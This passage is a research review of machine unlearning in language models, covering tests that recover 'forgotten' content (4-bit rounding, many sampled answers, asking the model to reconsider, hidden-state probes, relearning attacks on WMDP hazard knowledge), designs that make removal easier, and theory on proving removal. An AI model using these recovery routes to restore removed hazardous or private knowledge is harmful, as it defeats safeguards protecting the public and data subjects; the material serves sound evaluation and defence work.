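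Q(w) = Δ × round(w ÷ Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight) ÷ 2ᴺ⁻¹.

In their example the largest weight is 200, so the step size Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 at 4 bits and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so the change remains. Developers usually keep the changes small during unlearning to protect the model's other abilities, so rounding can easily erase them.

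The table gives scores from the MUSE test on the Harry Potter books, before and after rounding to 4 bits.

| Model | Verbatim recall | Recall at 4 bits | Knowledge | Knowledge at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 13.6 | 28.9 | 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.0 | 17.9 | 2.9 | 33.7 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 34.6 |
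| NPO with retain loss | 0.4 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 31.9 |

After removal by methods that try to protect other abilities, models kept an average of 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent when rounded to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. On the news articles, two 4-bit quantisation methods more elaborate than simple rounding gave results similar to those of 4-bit rounding.

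Feng and colleagues' objection does not apply here, because rounding adds no information about Harry Potter. The retrained reference model's scores fell slightly after rounding, which confirms this. Scores for gradient ascent without any protection stayed at zero, but only because the method had ruined the model.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, makes larger changes to fewer parts of the model, choosing the parts the forget loss is most sensitive to. With SURE, the NPO model's verbatim recall at 4 bits was zero, and its knowledge score was 24.4, almost the same as the reference's. But the larger changes can also harm the model. In the version based on gradient ascent with a retain loss, the score on a test of truthful answers fell from 35.1 to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues also found the method very sensitive to its settings.

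### Asking the same question many times

Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, but chatbots usually sample, so an answer with a low probability will appear sooner or later. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this by taking the most revealing of k answers:

leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k),

where each S scores one answer from 0 to 1 by how fully it gives away the forgotten content. If the score is always 0 or 1 and each answer has a 2 per cent chance of leaking, 128 answers give a 92 per cent chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.98¹²⁸).

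The scores are estimated from 200 sampled answers to each question about the forgotten TOFU authors. In the table, GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain loss, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO.

| Model | One answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
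| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. That is too strong, because the second row shows that a model never trained on the authors also "leaks" 62 per cent of the answers in 128 attempts, presumably by guessing. One of their examples comes from a news article about Polish bus route 666, which was being renumbered. The original model answered 669, and so did the retrained reference in one of 64 attempts, although it was never trained on the article. NPO's excess over the reference grows from 0.04 with one answer to 0.12 with 128, so some knowledge probably survived, but much less than the raw score of 0.745 implies. BLUR-NPO leaks less than the reference.

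RULE, the paper's own method, samples answers from the model during unlearning, adds the revealing ones to the forget set, and trains again. It almost eliminates leakage without reducing the score on the remaining authors, but it makes the model much worse at guessing than one that never saw the forgotten authors. That might be welcome when the goal is to suppress a hazardous fact, but if a person wants no sign that their data were ever in the training set, unnaturally poor guessing could reveal that they were, much like the large positive privacy scores in MUSE.

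### Asking the model to reconsider

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested what happens when a user questions a model's first answer. They used WMDP's four-option biology questions. In one version, they only asked the model to reconsider. In another, they told it when its answer was wrong and excluded that option from its second attempt.

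A model that guesses scores 25 per cent in the first version. In the second, a model that guesses both times scores 50 per cent overall, because it gets a quarter of the questions right on the first try and a third of the rest on the second. The last column of the table therefore counts only questions that the model first got wrong, for which chance is 33 per cent.

| Model | First answer | After reconsidering | Second attempt after an error |
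|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 24.9 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO with retain loss | 25.4 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 36.8 |
| Zephyr 7B, NPO | 24.7 | 25.1 | 59.1 |

The Llama models trained with NPO regained about half or more of their lost accuracy when asked to reconsider without any hint to the right answer. They also did better than the original model on second attempts, probably because the original model's errors were on harder questions. Three different unlearned models had the same first-round score, 24.90 per cent. This would happen if they nearly always chose the same letter. If so, unlearning had mainly disrupted their first choice of an option.

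RMU looks much more robust, but this may be partly because the model stops changing its answers when the user objects. If a model repeats a wrong answer whatever the user says, we can't tell whether it still has the right one. The original Llama changed its answer 99.8 per cent of the time when told it was wrong, while the RMU version did so only 17.6 per cent of the time. When Pan and Wang strengthened gradient ascent and NPO, accuracy in the second round fell and those models also almost stopped changing their answers.

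Llama models also answered more questions about the removed content correctly after several exchanges, even when those exchanges shared neither the topic nor the multiple-choice format of the test. Zephyr improved only when the earlier questions shared the format, and it improved more when they also shared the topic. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that the form of a text can matter more than its subject.

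### Looking for traces in the hidden states

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors. It can pick up information that never reaches the output, but it may also respond to irrelevant differences between texts. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes to distinguish passages that a model had memorised, such as the opening of a common software licence, from rewritten versions that it had not. They then tested each probe on a passage left out of its training. To allow for differences that have nothing to do with memorisation, they subtracted the accuracy of a probe that tells two rewritten versions apart:

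gap = (accuracy, memorised against rewritten) − (accuracy, rewritten against rewritten).

The gap, averaged over the layers, was 0.35 for Pythia-70M, 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 for Mistral 7B. The models therefore seem to have some general signal that a text is memorised, regardless of its wording.

In a small transformer trained to recite one sentence, the probe still detected this sign with 100 per cent accuracy after each of five unlearning methods and after a direct edit to the weights. Training the model to imitate one that had never memorised the sentence reduced the accuracy only to 92.2 per cent. Four of the unlearning methods gave the same pattern on Pythia-70M.

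A probe result is weaker evidence than a recovered passage. In the same test, an untrained copy of Pythia-70M with random weights had an average gap of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model. More than half of the signal may therefore come from the texts and the architecture, although the untrained model's gap appeared in different layers. The most generous way of scoring the probes can also produce high scores by chance, since one run in twenty reached 92.9 per cent with shuffled labels. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction that the probe uses, the gap at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited almost as well as before. The probe may therefore detect that a passage is familiar without depending on whatever stores its words.

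A model can still contain memorised information when probe accuracy is low. Rupa and Andy's suppression method trains the model so that the probe can't detect memorised passages, but in some runs it reversed the probe's labels. Swapping the labels of a probe that is wrong on 95 per cent of texts makes it 95 per cent accurate, so the information is still there. Rupa and Andy recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy.

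### Changes that retraining does not reverse

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that unlearning mostly changes the few strong directions in which internal vectors vary most, called dominant components, and that retraining often reverses more than 90 per cent of those changes. In their simplified model, the share of the change that T steps of retraining reverse in direction k is

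recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T),

where σₖ² is the variance in that direction and c is a constant. If cσₖ²T is 3 for a strong direction, retraining reverses 95 per cent of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3 per cent.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore subtracts the strong directions from the vectors before calculating the unlearning loss. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's scores on WMDP computer security questions after Deeb and Roger's retraining test. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6 per cent on these questions and 65.1 per cent on MMLU. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the MLP layers away from their original values. CIR is an earlier technique that removes strong directions from the gradients.

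| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

MCU alone made little difference. When combined with MLP Breaking, CIR accounted for most of the improvement and MCU added 5.6 points. With all three, accuracy after retraining was only 6.6 points above chance, and MMLU hardly fell. CIR and MCU both avoid the strong directions, so the results support Xiao and colleagues' account of why retraining works, even though MCU, their own addition, contributed less than CIR.

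### Training a new model on the old one's answers

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second one on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they next trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned it far faster. Any test that compares only outputs, including TOFU's statistical comparison with a retrained reference, could miss such a difference.

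A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training one model on another's predictions is called distillation. Lee and colleagues suggest unlearning with any standard method, then distilling the result into a new model. The new model learns from the old one's outputs, so it doesn't acquire most of the knowledge that unlearning only hid. Distillation also slowed relearning in similar experiments with arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The benefit was smaller after RMU, which had separated the two sets of skills less well.

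Starting from random weights is expensive, so a variant called UNDO only damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to replace. More damage makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the compute.

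That is a modest saving for anyone who cannot afford retraining. UNDO's larger advantage may be that developers had to label only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires them to check all of it. UNDO also adds little cost for a company that already plans to distil its model into a cheaper one.

The evidence from larger models is less favourable. On Gemma 2 2B, UNDO made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used text equal to only 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining data.

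### Which methods have faced which tests

A removal claim has to hold for every route by which the content could return, and Xu and colleagues consider the claim unsupported if a test is missing. A blank in the table below means that none of the experiments described above covers that combination. The gradient ascent and NPO rows include versions with and without a retain loss, and the rounding entries apply to versions that kept the model usable. The sampling column gives leak@128 scores on TOFU. Gradient ascent and NPO have results for every test, but each of the five defences has results for only one.

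| Method | Retraining on the same kind of content | Harmless text with the same structure | Rounding to 4 bits | Many sampled answers | Reconsidering | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Mostly returns if learned in pretraining | Returns | Returns | 0.84 | Partly returns | Still detects it |
| NPO | Depends on answer format | Returns | Returns | 0.75 | Partly returns | Still detects it |
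| RMU | Mostly returns | | | Leakage rises on WMDP | Little returns, but answers are rigid | Still detects it |
| Rephrased forget set | | Does not return | | | | |
| SURE | | | Recitation stays low | | | |
| RULE | | | | 0.04 | | |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | Little returns | | | | | |
| Distillation after unlearning | Returns slowly | | | | | |
| Retrained reference | Learned slowly, as if new | | No rise | 0.62 | | |

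## Is removal easier if the model is trained with removal in mind?

A developer who expects deletion requests can plan for them before training, either by storing content that may need removal in known weights or by keeping it out of the weights. In small and medium-sized models, several such designs come close to matching a model retrained without that content. Most of them require the developer to decide in advance what might need to be removed.

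### Why ordinary training mixes memory with ability

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a GPT-2-style model on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 more that each appeared 128 times. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated text and switch them off. Switching off these neurons harmed the model's predictions of new stories more when the memorised text was an ordinary story than when it included a random string.

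One reason is that gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights. Suppose a passage has two features of strength 1, one unique to it and one that it shares with other text, and the model must raise the next word's score by 1. Training could add 1 to the unique feature's weight, or 0.5 to each feature's weight. The sum of the squared weights is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so training tends towards the second. Half of the memory then sits in a weight that the model also uses for other text. Ghosal and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a two-layer linear network.

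Repetition adds to the problem. The model learns a passage when it appears, partly forgets it while training on other text, and learns it again at the next repetition. It forgets the exact wording because other text doesn't reinforce it, whereas nearly all text reinforces general patterns such as rules of grammar. Each round of relearning can involve any weight in the network, so traces of the passage spread. When the researchers showed a model one story every 40 training steps, its loss on that story was still rising and falling sharply late in training.

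Ghosal and colleagues conclude that this entanglement is inherent in current training and fundamentally limits later removal. Their theorem doesn't establish that for transformers, and other evidence suggests the entanglement is only partial. Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit stopped most recitation without harming logical reasoning. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that training a model on text it had generated without a prompt reduced verbatim recall and improved its general ability, even though nobody had specified what to forget.

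### Neurons reserved for a passage

To make memorised text easier to remove, Ghosal and colleagues reserved one set of neurons for repeated passages and trained the rest, the general neurons, on all other text. The model predicted new text worse because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages. Deleting the reserved neurons made its predictions worse still, because the general neurons had come to depend on their output during training.

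Memorization sinks avoid both problems by letting every text train the shared neurons. In the small experiments, 70 per cent of the neurons in each MLP layer were active for all text, and the other 30 per cent formed a pool. A fixed rule used each passage's identifier to select 30 per cent of the pool. The same neurons were therefore active whenever that passage appeared, while most other passages left most of them inactive.

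These protected neurons forget less between repetitions, so when the passage returns, its loss is already low and the shared neurons have little left to learn. The shared neurons also can't depend on any particular pool neuron, because each one is usually off. After training, the developer drops the whole pool.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text with some repeated children's stories. Dropping the pool closed at least half, but not all, of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, so the shared neurons probably still held some of the memory. The models predicted new stories at least as well as models that had seen each story only once. The researchers measured loss, not whether the models could recite the stories, and left extraction attacks to later work.

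The method also needs consistent identifiers. It tolerated errors in 10 per cent of them but worked much less well when 50 per cent were wrong. Near-duplicates may cause trouble because, if each variant of a passage had its own identifier, each would train different pool neurons, and the shared neurons would learn what the variants have in common.

Dropping the pool removes every memorised passage at once, including quotations that users want. A follow-up, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), gave each source its own selection of neurons so that a developer could switch off one source at a time. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, and each article used 100 from the pool.

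Removing an article meant activating the neurons of the most similar other article instead. The model then did about as badly as the retrained reference on facts found only in the removed article, and kept facts that other articles also contained. In a second experiment, after the seven Harry Potter books were removed, the model relearned them no faster than one that had never seen them. By contrast, ten steps of further training reversed unlearning with NPO. On four general tests, the design averaged 0.560, compared with 0.555 for an ordinary transformer.

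In these tests, the article each question was about was known in advance. A chatbot would have to pick the right set of neurons from 6 million sets, and the study did not measure how often it would succeed.

Switching neurons off also leaves their weights in place, so anyone with the weights could switch them on again. Ghosal and colleagues mention setting the weights to zero as a permanent alternative, but this would affect other articles because each pool neuron serves one article in 80, or about 75,000 in total. If a developer zeroed the neurons of 100 articles, about (79/80)¹⁰⁰, or 28 per cent, of the pool would survive. A larger pool would help, but permanent deletion in the tested design could handle only a small number of requests.

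### Steering a subject into chosen weights

During training, a developer can control which weights change in response to text on a broad subject such as virology. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (*Gradient Routing*, 2024) did this by multiplying the gradients by a mask that depended on the text. In a 700-million-parameter model, they directed the gradients for 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

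Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on general web text, so the damage wasn't selective at first. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text and tried to restore its knowledge of virology with two examples. After that, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on general text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a less disruptive version called selective gradient masking. It divides the weights into θ_forget, which the developer will delete, and θ_retain, and treats three kinds of training text differently:

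| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | θ_forget only |
| Labelled as wanted | θ_retain only | θ_retain only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second row teaches the model to work without θ_forget. After training, the developer sets θ_forget to zero.

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each block. The model needed 5 to 6 per cent more compute to reach the same loss on general text. They then trained it further on biology until it matched an ordinary model. This took 350 steps, compared with 325 for a model trained without biology articles and 50 for one unlearned with RMU.

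A developer who can label biology articles could leave them out of training, so the main reason to route them instead is that labels are incomplete. Once the reserved weights have learned a subject, they also respond to unlabelled text about it. This lowers the model's error on that text and leaves less for the other weights to learn, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 20 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. A filter with the same labels would have let the model learn from all 144 million.

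Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp separate small MLP modules, so that one training run could produce versions with different abilities. Producing five versions this way took a fifth as much training as five models trained on filtered data. They scored each version by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. With half of the training data unlabelled, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. This is still high, partly because a model can learn much of what it needs to predict a virology paper from general text.

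In a simpler design, Roland and colleagues trained a base model without the four subjects, froze it, and added an adapter for each subject. The adapters did about as well as these modules when all the labels were correct, but the modules did better when labels were missing or several subjects had to be active together.

The reserved weights also need enough capacity. *LACUNA* (2026) confined invented personal details to a fixed share of the weights in models with one and seven billion parameters. The models memorised the details reliably with 5 per cent of the weights, but not with 1 or 2 per cent. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since used routing with models of up to 32 billion parameters, but only in adapters attached to a finished model, so it cannot help remove what that model learned in pretraining.

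### Separate models and separate experts

Deletion can be exact if the parts of a system are trained on separate data. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues introduced one such method, SISA, in 2021. As Cloud and colleagues summarise it, SISA divides the training data into shards and trains an independent model on each. The system then combines the models' predictions. To delete a document, the developer drops the model trained on it or retrains that model without it. With 20 equal shards, retraining one model takes about a twentieth of the computation used in the original training.

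This suits language models poorly, because each one would learn from only a twentieth of the text. Repeated passages cause a further difficulty. If m copies fall at random into S shards, the expected number of affected shards is

S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵐ].

If 100 copies of a text are distributed at random among 20 shards, an average of 19.9 shards will contain at least one copy, so the developer would have to retrain nearly everything. The developer could avoid this by putting all the copies in one shard, but would have to find them first.

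Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) kept more of the benefit of shared training in *FlexOlmo*. They began with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public text. For each of seven further datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts, they trained a separate set of MLPs, called an expert, on 50 billion tokens while keeping the public weights frozen. In the combined model, a router chooses four of the eight experts (these seven and the public one) for each token.

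The combined model averaged 52.4 on a broad set of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks. However, running several experts takes more compute, and a smaller version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

Shi and colleagues guarantee that removing an expert completely removes its data. This holds most clearly for the version trained without the optional last step of tuning the router for all the experts together, because that step could leave slight traces of a removed expert in how the router treats the others. Skipping it lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

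The developer can therefore easily comply when a publisher withdraws a whole archive. But if a journalist wants one article removed, the developer has to either retrain the news expert on the remaining text or discard it, along with everything it learned from other news articles.

### Facts in a database instead of the weights

Limited memory language models learn to look up facts so that they have less need to memorise them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, inserted database queries into 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. Before the date in "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", for example, the training text contains a query for Napoleon's birth date and the database's answer. The loss is

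L = −Σ mₜ log p(token t | earlier tokens),

where mₜ is 0 for the tokens of the database's answer and 1 for nearly everything else. The model gets no training signal for guessing the answer. It does learn to predict the date in the sentence itself, but it can do that by copying the answer it has just received.

To prepare the text, GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learned from these examples to mark the rest, which produced a database of 54.6 million facts. When a model with 382 million parameters wrote biographies, a trusted source supported 31.9 per cent of its statements. The figure was 14.0 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0 per cent for Llama 2 7B.

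The model passed the TOFU test once the relevant entries were deleted, as did Co-LMLM, a similar model. But in another test, with the database switched off, it still correctly completed 38.5 per cent of factual statements, compared with 52.0 per cent for the ordinary model. Some of these may have been guesses, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights. Deleting Napoleon's birth date from the database therefore does not guarantee that the model has lost it. The method also covers only facts that can be expressed as a subject, a relation and a value, so it does not address a novelist's wording.

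### Keeping the content out

Deduplication, which removes repeated copies before training, is the simplest way to reduce recitation, and developers don't need to know which passages will cause complaints. But it can make a model worse when repetition is useful. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, models trained on repeated stories predicted new stories better than models trained on each story only once. Deduplication also misses near-duplicates and doesn't remove facts that many pages state in different words.

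The goldfish loss, from *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024), leaves out some tokens when it calculates the training loss. It skips the same tokens each time a passage recurs, because otherwise the model would eventually learn them all. If the model skips one token in k, and predicts trained tokens with probability p and skipped ones with probability q, it recites n tokens with probability

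p^(n − n/k) × q^(n/k).

If training skips one token in three, and the model predicts each trained token correctly with probability p = 0.999 and each skipped token with probability q = 0.95, it has a 75 per cent chance of reproducing a 16-token passage, compared with 98 per cent after ordinary training. For a 256-token passage, the chance is about 1 per cent, compared with 77 per cent.

Skipping far fewer tokens can also work. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that skipped 2 per cent of tokens. After 128 exposures to a text, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 for overlap with most passages, where 1 is a perfect match. The goldfish models stayed below 0.4 and did about as well as ordinary ones on general tests. This protects long passages much better than short secrets. A four-token phone number would have about a 92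 per cent chance (0.98⁴) of containing no skipped token.

Filtering removes whole documents on an unwanted subject from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens after text related to biological threats was removed. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter discarded all of these, which made up 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. A gentler version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

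The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities, but Shilov and colleagues put the filter's precision at 44 per cent, so more than half of what it removed was probably harmless. The models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, as any model retrained without that information could.

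Filtering seems to become more effective as models grow. Roland and colleagues compared filtered and ordinary models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and found that the gap between them on the removed subjects widened with model size. They found almost no gap on the subjects they kept.

### Requests that nobody planned for

Each approach commits the developer to a choice that is hard to change once training has finished.

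| Approach | What the developer must decide or know first | Later request that it cannot meet |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization sinks | Which texts are copies of one another | Remove one passage and keep the others |
| Neurons for each source | How to divide the data into sources | Remove part of a source, or a fact that many sources state |
| Gradient routing and masking | Which subjects to isolate, with some labelled examples | Remove a subject that had no reserved weights |
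| SISA | Which shard each document belongs to | Remove widely copied text without retraining most shards |
| FlexOlmo | Which datasets get their own expert | Remove one document without retraining its expert |
| Limited memory models | Which facts belong in the database | Remove wording, or a fact that the weights learned anyway |
| Deduplication | What counts as a copy | Remove anything the model has learned |
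| Goldfish loss | How many tokens to skip | Remove a fact or a short string |
| Filtering | Which subjects to exclude | Remove anything that passed the filter |

Suppose a woman asks a developer to remove her phone number, which appears on 40 web pages. If each page is a separate source, the developer has to find all 40 and switch them off, and the model also loses any other facts that only those pages contain. With a limited memory model, the developer might have to delete only one database entry, if the program that marked the facts recognised the number as a fact. Most of the other designs would require retraining on a large share of the data or using the methods described in earlier sections.

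Dividing the data more finely would help with such requests but make it harder to choose the right neurons for each question. Commercial chatbots also go through instruction tuning and other training after pretraining, and neither Ghosal and colleagues nor Roland and colleagues know whether the separation survives this. Later training could copy content from the reserved weights into the shared ones.

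## Can removal be proved?

Tests can show that a model still holds some content, but passing them cannot prove that the content is gone, because a later test may still reveal it. A proof has to start from a definition of removal and cover every possible output. Researchers have such proofs for some simple models. For ordinary language models, most of the theory so far explains why the common removal methods lack them.

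### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training involves chance, because the weights start from random values and the text arrives in random order. Two developers who each retrained a model without the same web page would end up with different weights, so an unlearned model cannot be expected to equal one particular retrained model. Exact unlearning, as Xu and colleagues define it, requires unlearning and retraining to produce the same distribution of models:

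P(unlearned model is in E) = P(retrained model is in E), for every set of models E.

E could be, for example, all the models that state a certain phone number when asked whose it is. Giving the same answers to a finite list of prompts is not enough.

Approximate unlearning allows a limited gap. In a common version,

P(unlearned model is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in E) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Suppose that ε is 0.1, δ is negligible, and 2 per cent of retrained models would guess the phone number. Then at most about 2.2 per cent of unlearned models may state it. Someone has to prove this limit for the procedure. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU have no such proof for language models, however close their test scores come to those of a retrained reference.

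### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy uses the same kind of inequality, but it compares training on a dataset D with training on a dataset D′ that lacks one record:

P(𝒜(D) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(𝒜(D′) is in E) + δ,

again in both directions. Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's effect on the weights and adding random noise.

A developer who trained a model with differential privacy could answer a request to delete one record by doing nothing, since the model already meets the approximate definition, but the record's small influence would remain. Xu and colleagues note that differential privacy limits influence during training and does not carry out later requests to remove particular information. Such a request may also concern something a chatbot stored in its memory after training, which the guarantee never covered.

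The guarantee also weakens when one request covers many records. For k records, ε becomes kε. If a phone number appears on 40 web pages and ε is 0.1 per page, the limit for all 40 is e⁴, or about 55. An outcome that has a 1 per cent chance without those pages could then have a chance of up to about 55 per cent with them. Lowering ε enough to prevent this would require more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

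### When the deleted example is not enough

Gradient ascent and the basic form of NPO use only the trained model and the text to be forgotten. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that for some learning algorithms no method of this kind can match retraining.

Their simplest example is a program that learns a threshold from numbers labelled positive or negative, where every number labelled positive is larger than every number labelled negative. The program returns the smallest number labelled positive, then classes that number and everything above it as positive.

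| Positive examples | Trained model | Correct model after deleting 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 and 9 | 3 | 9 |

In both cases the unlearning method receives a model that consists of the number 3 and a request to delete the example 3, so it has to respond in the same way. Always returning 5 is wrong for the second dataset, and always returning 9 is wrong for the first. Choosing between them at random only spreads the errors over both datasets.

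The definition of approximate unlearning quantifies this failure. Radić and colleagues compare the method's output with its output when given the correctly retrained model and an empty request. They also require the method to leave that model nearly unchanged. Without this condition, a method could pass by returning the same useless model every time. Suppose the method leaves the retrained model unchanged in 99 per cent of cases. For at least one of the two datasets, deleting 3 gives the wrong threshold at least half the time, compared with 1 per cent when the method is given the retrained model and an empty request. The ratio is 50, so with δ at zero, ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. If the method always leaves a retrained model unchanged, no finite ε is large enough.

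The same thing happens with a median. The datasets −10, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 10 both have a median of 0, but after the two zeros are deleted, the correct medians are −10 and 10. For a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible margin, the correct models after deleting a single example can be arbitrarily far apart.

Radić and colleagues also prove a more general result for any learner that minimises its training errors, provided that a limited number of labelled examples can single out each model it could return. They build a forget set that repeats the examples for one model so many times that they outweigh the rest of the data. Every dataset containing this forget set therefore produces the same model. Once the forget set is deleted, the correct model is the one the remaining examples would have produced, but the trained model contains no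 information about which one that is.

### The extra information a model would need

The threshold learner could handle the request if it had stored the 5 or the 9 along with the 3. To handle requests that delete more examples, it would have to store more. With positive examples at 3, 5, 9 and 14, the correct answer is 5 after deleting the 3, 9 after deleting the 3 and the 5, and 14 after deleting all but the last. A model that must handle all of these requests has to keep, in effect, the whole list.

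Radić and colleagues measure this with mutual information, the number of bits that a model M reveals about its training data S. Let W₁, W₂ and so on be the correct models after different possible requests. Then, roughly,

I(M; S) ≥ Σ H(Wᵢ | earlier requests and their correct models) − allowance for errors,

where H is the number of bits needed to specify Wᵢ for someone who already knows what follows the bar. The sum counts only new information, since several requests may have the same answer.

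For thresholds, N possible positions are divided into n equal bins, and one example is drawn from each. The ordinary model carries log₂(N/n) bits about the data. Supporting exact deletion of up to m examples at once, where m is at most half of n, requires at least m times as many bits. With 1,000 examples and 1,024,000 positions, the ordinary model carries 10 bits. Supporting the deletion of any 500 examples takes at least 5,000 bits, half of the 10,000 needed to record the positions of all 1,000 examples.

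Ridge regression, a standard way to fit a line or a set of coefficients, can discard even more information about its training data. If a category has equal numbers of examples labelled +1 and −1, its fitted coefficient is zero, however many pairs there are. If one of the +1 examples is then deleted, the correct coefficient is −1/2 if there was one pair and −1/6 if there were three (with the method's penalty set to 1), so it can't be calculated from the original coefficient alone. In the worst case that Radić and colleagues construct, the fitted coefficients carry no information about the data, but exact deletion of single examples needs about a fifth of a bit of information per training example.

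A model that can forget on request may have to memorise more in the meantime, which is a privacy problem. A developer could keep the extra information in a separate file, but the method would then no longer be forget-only, and the file would also need to be protected and deleted.

### How far this applies to language models

The theorems concern guarantees that hold for every dataset and every request, so a forget-only method could still succeed on the requests people actually make. Two language models trained on different text would also hardly ever have identical weights, whereas two thresholds learned from different data can be identical. Radić and colleagues extend their result to models that are only close in distribution, but the extended result gets weaker as the distributions diverge, and they leave applying it to current architectures for later work.

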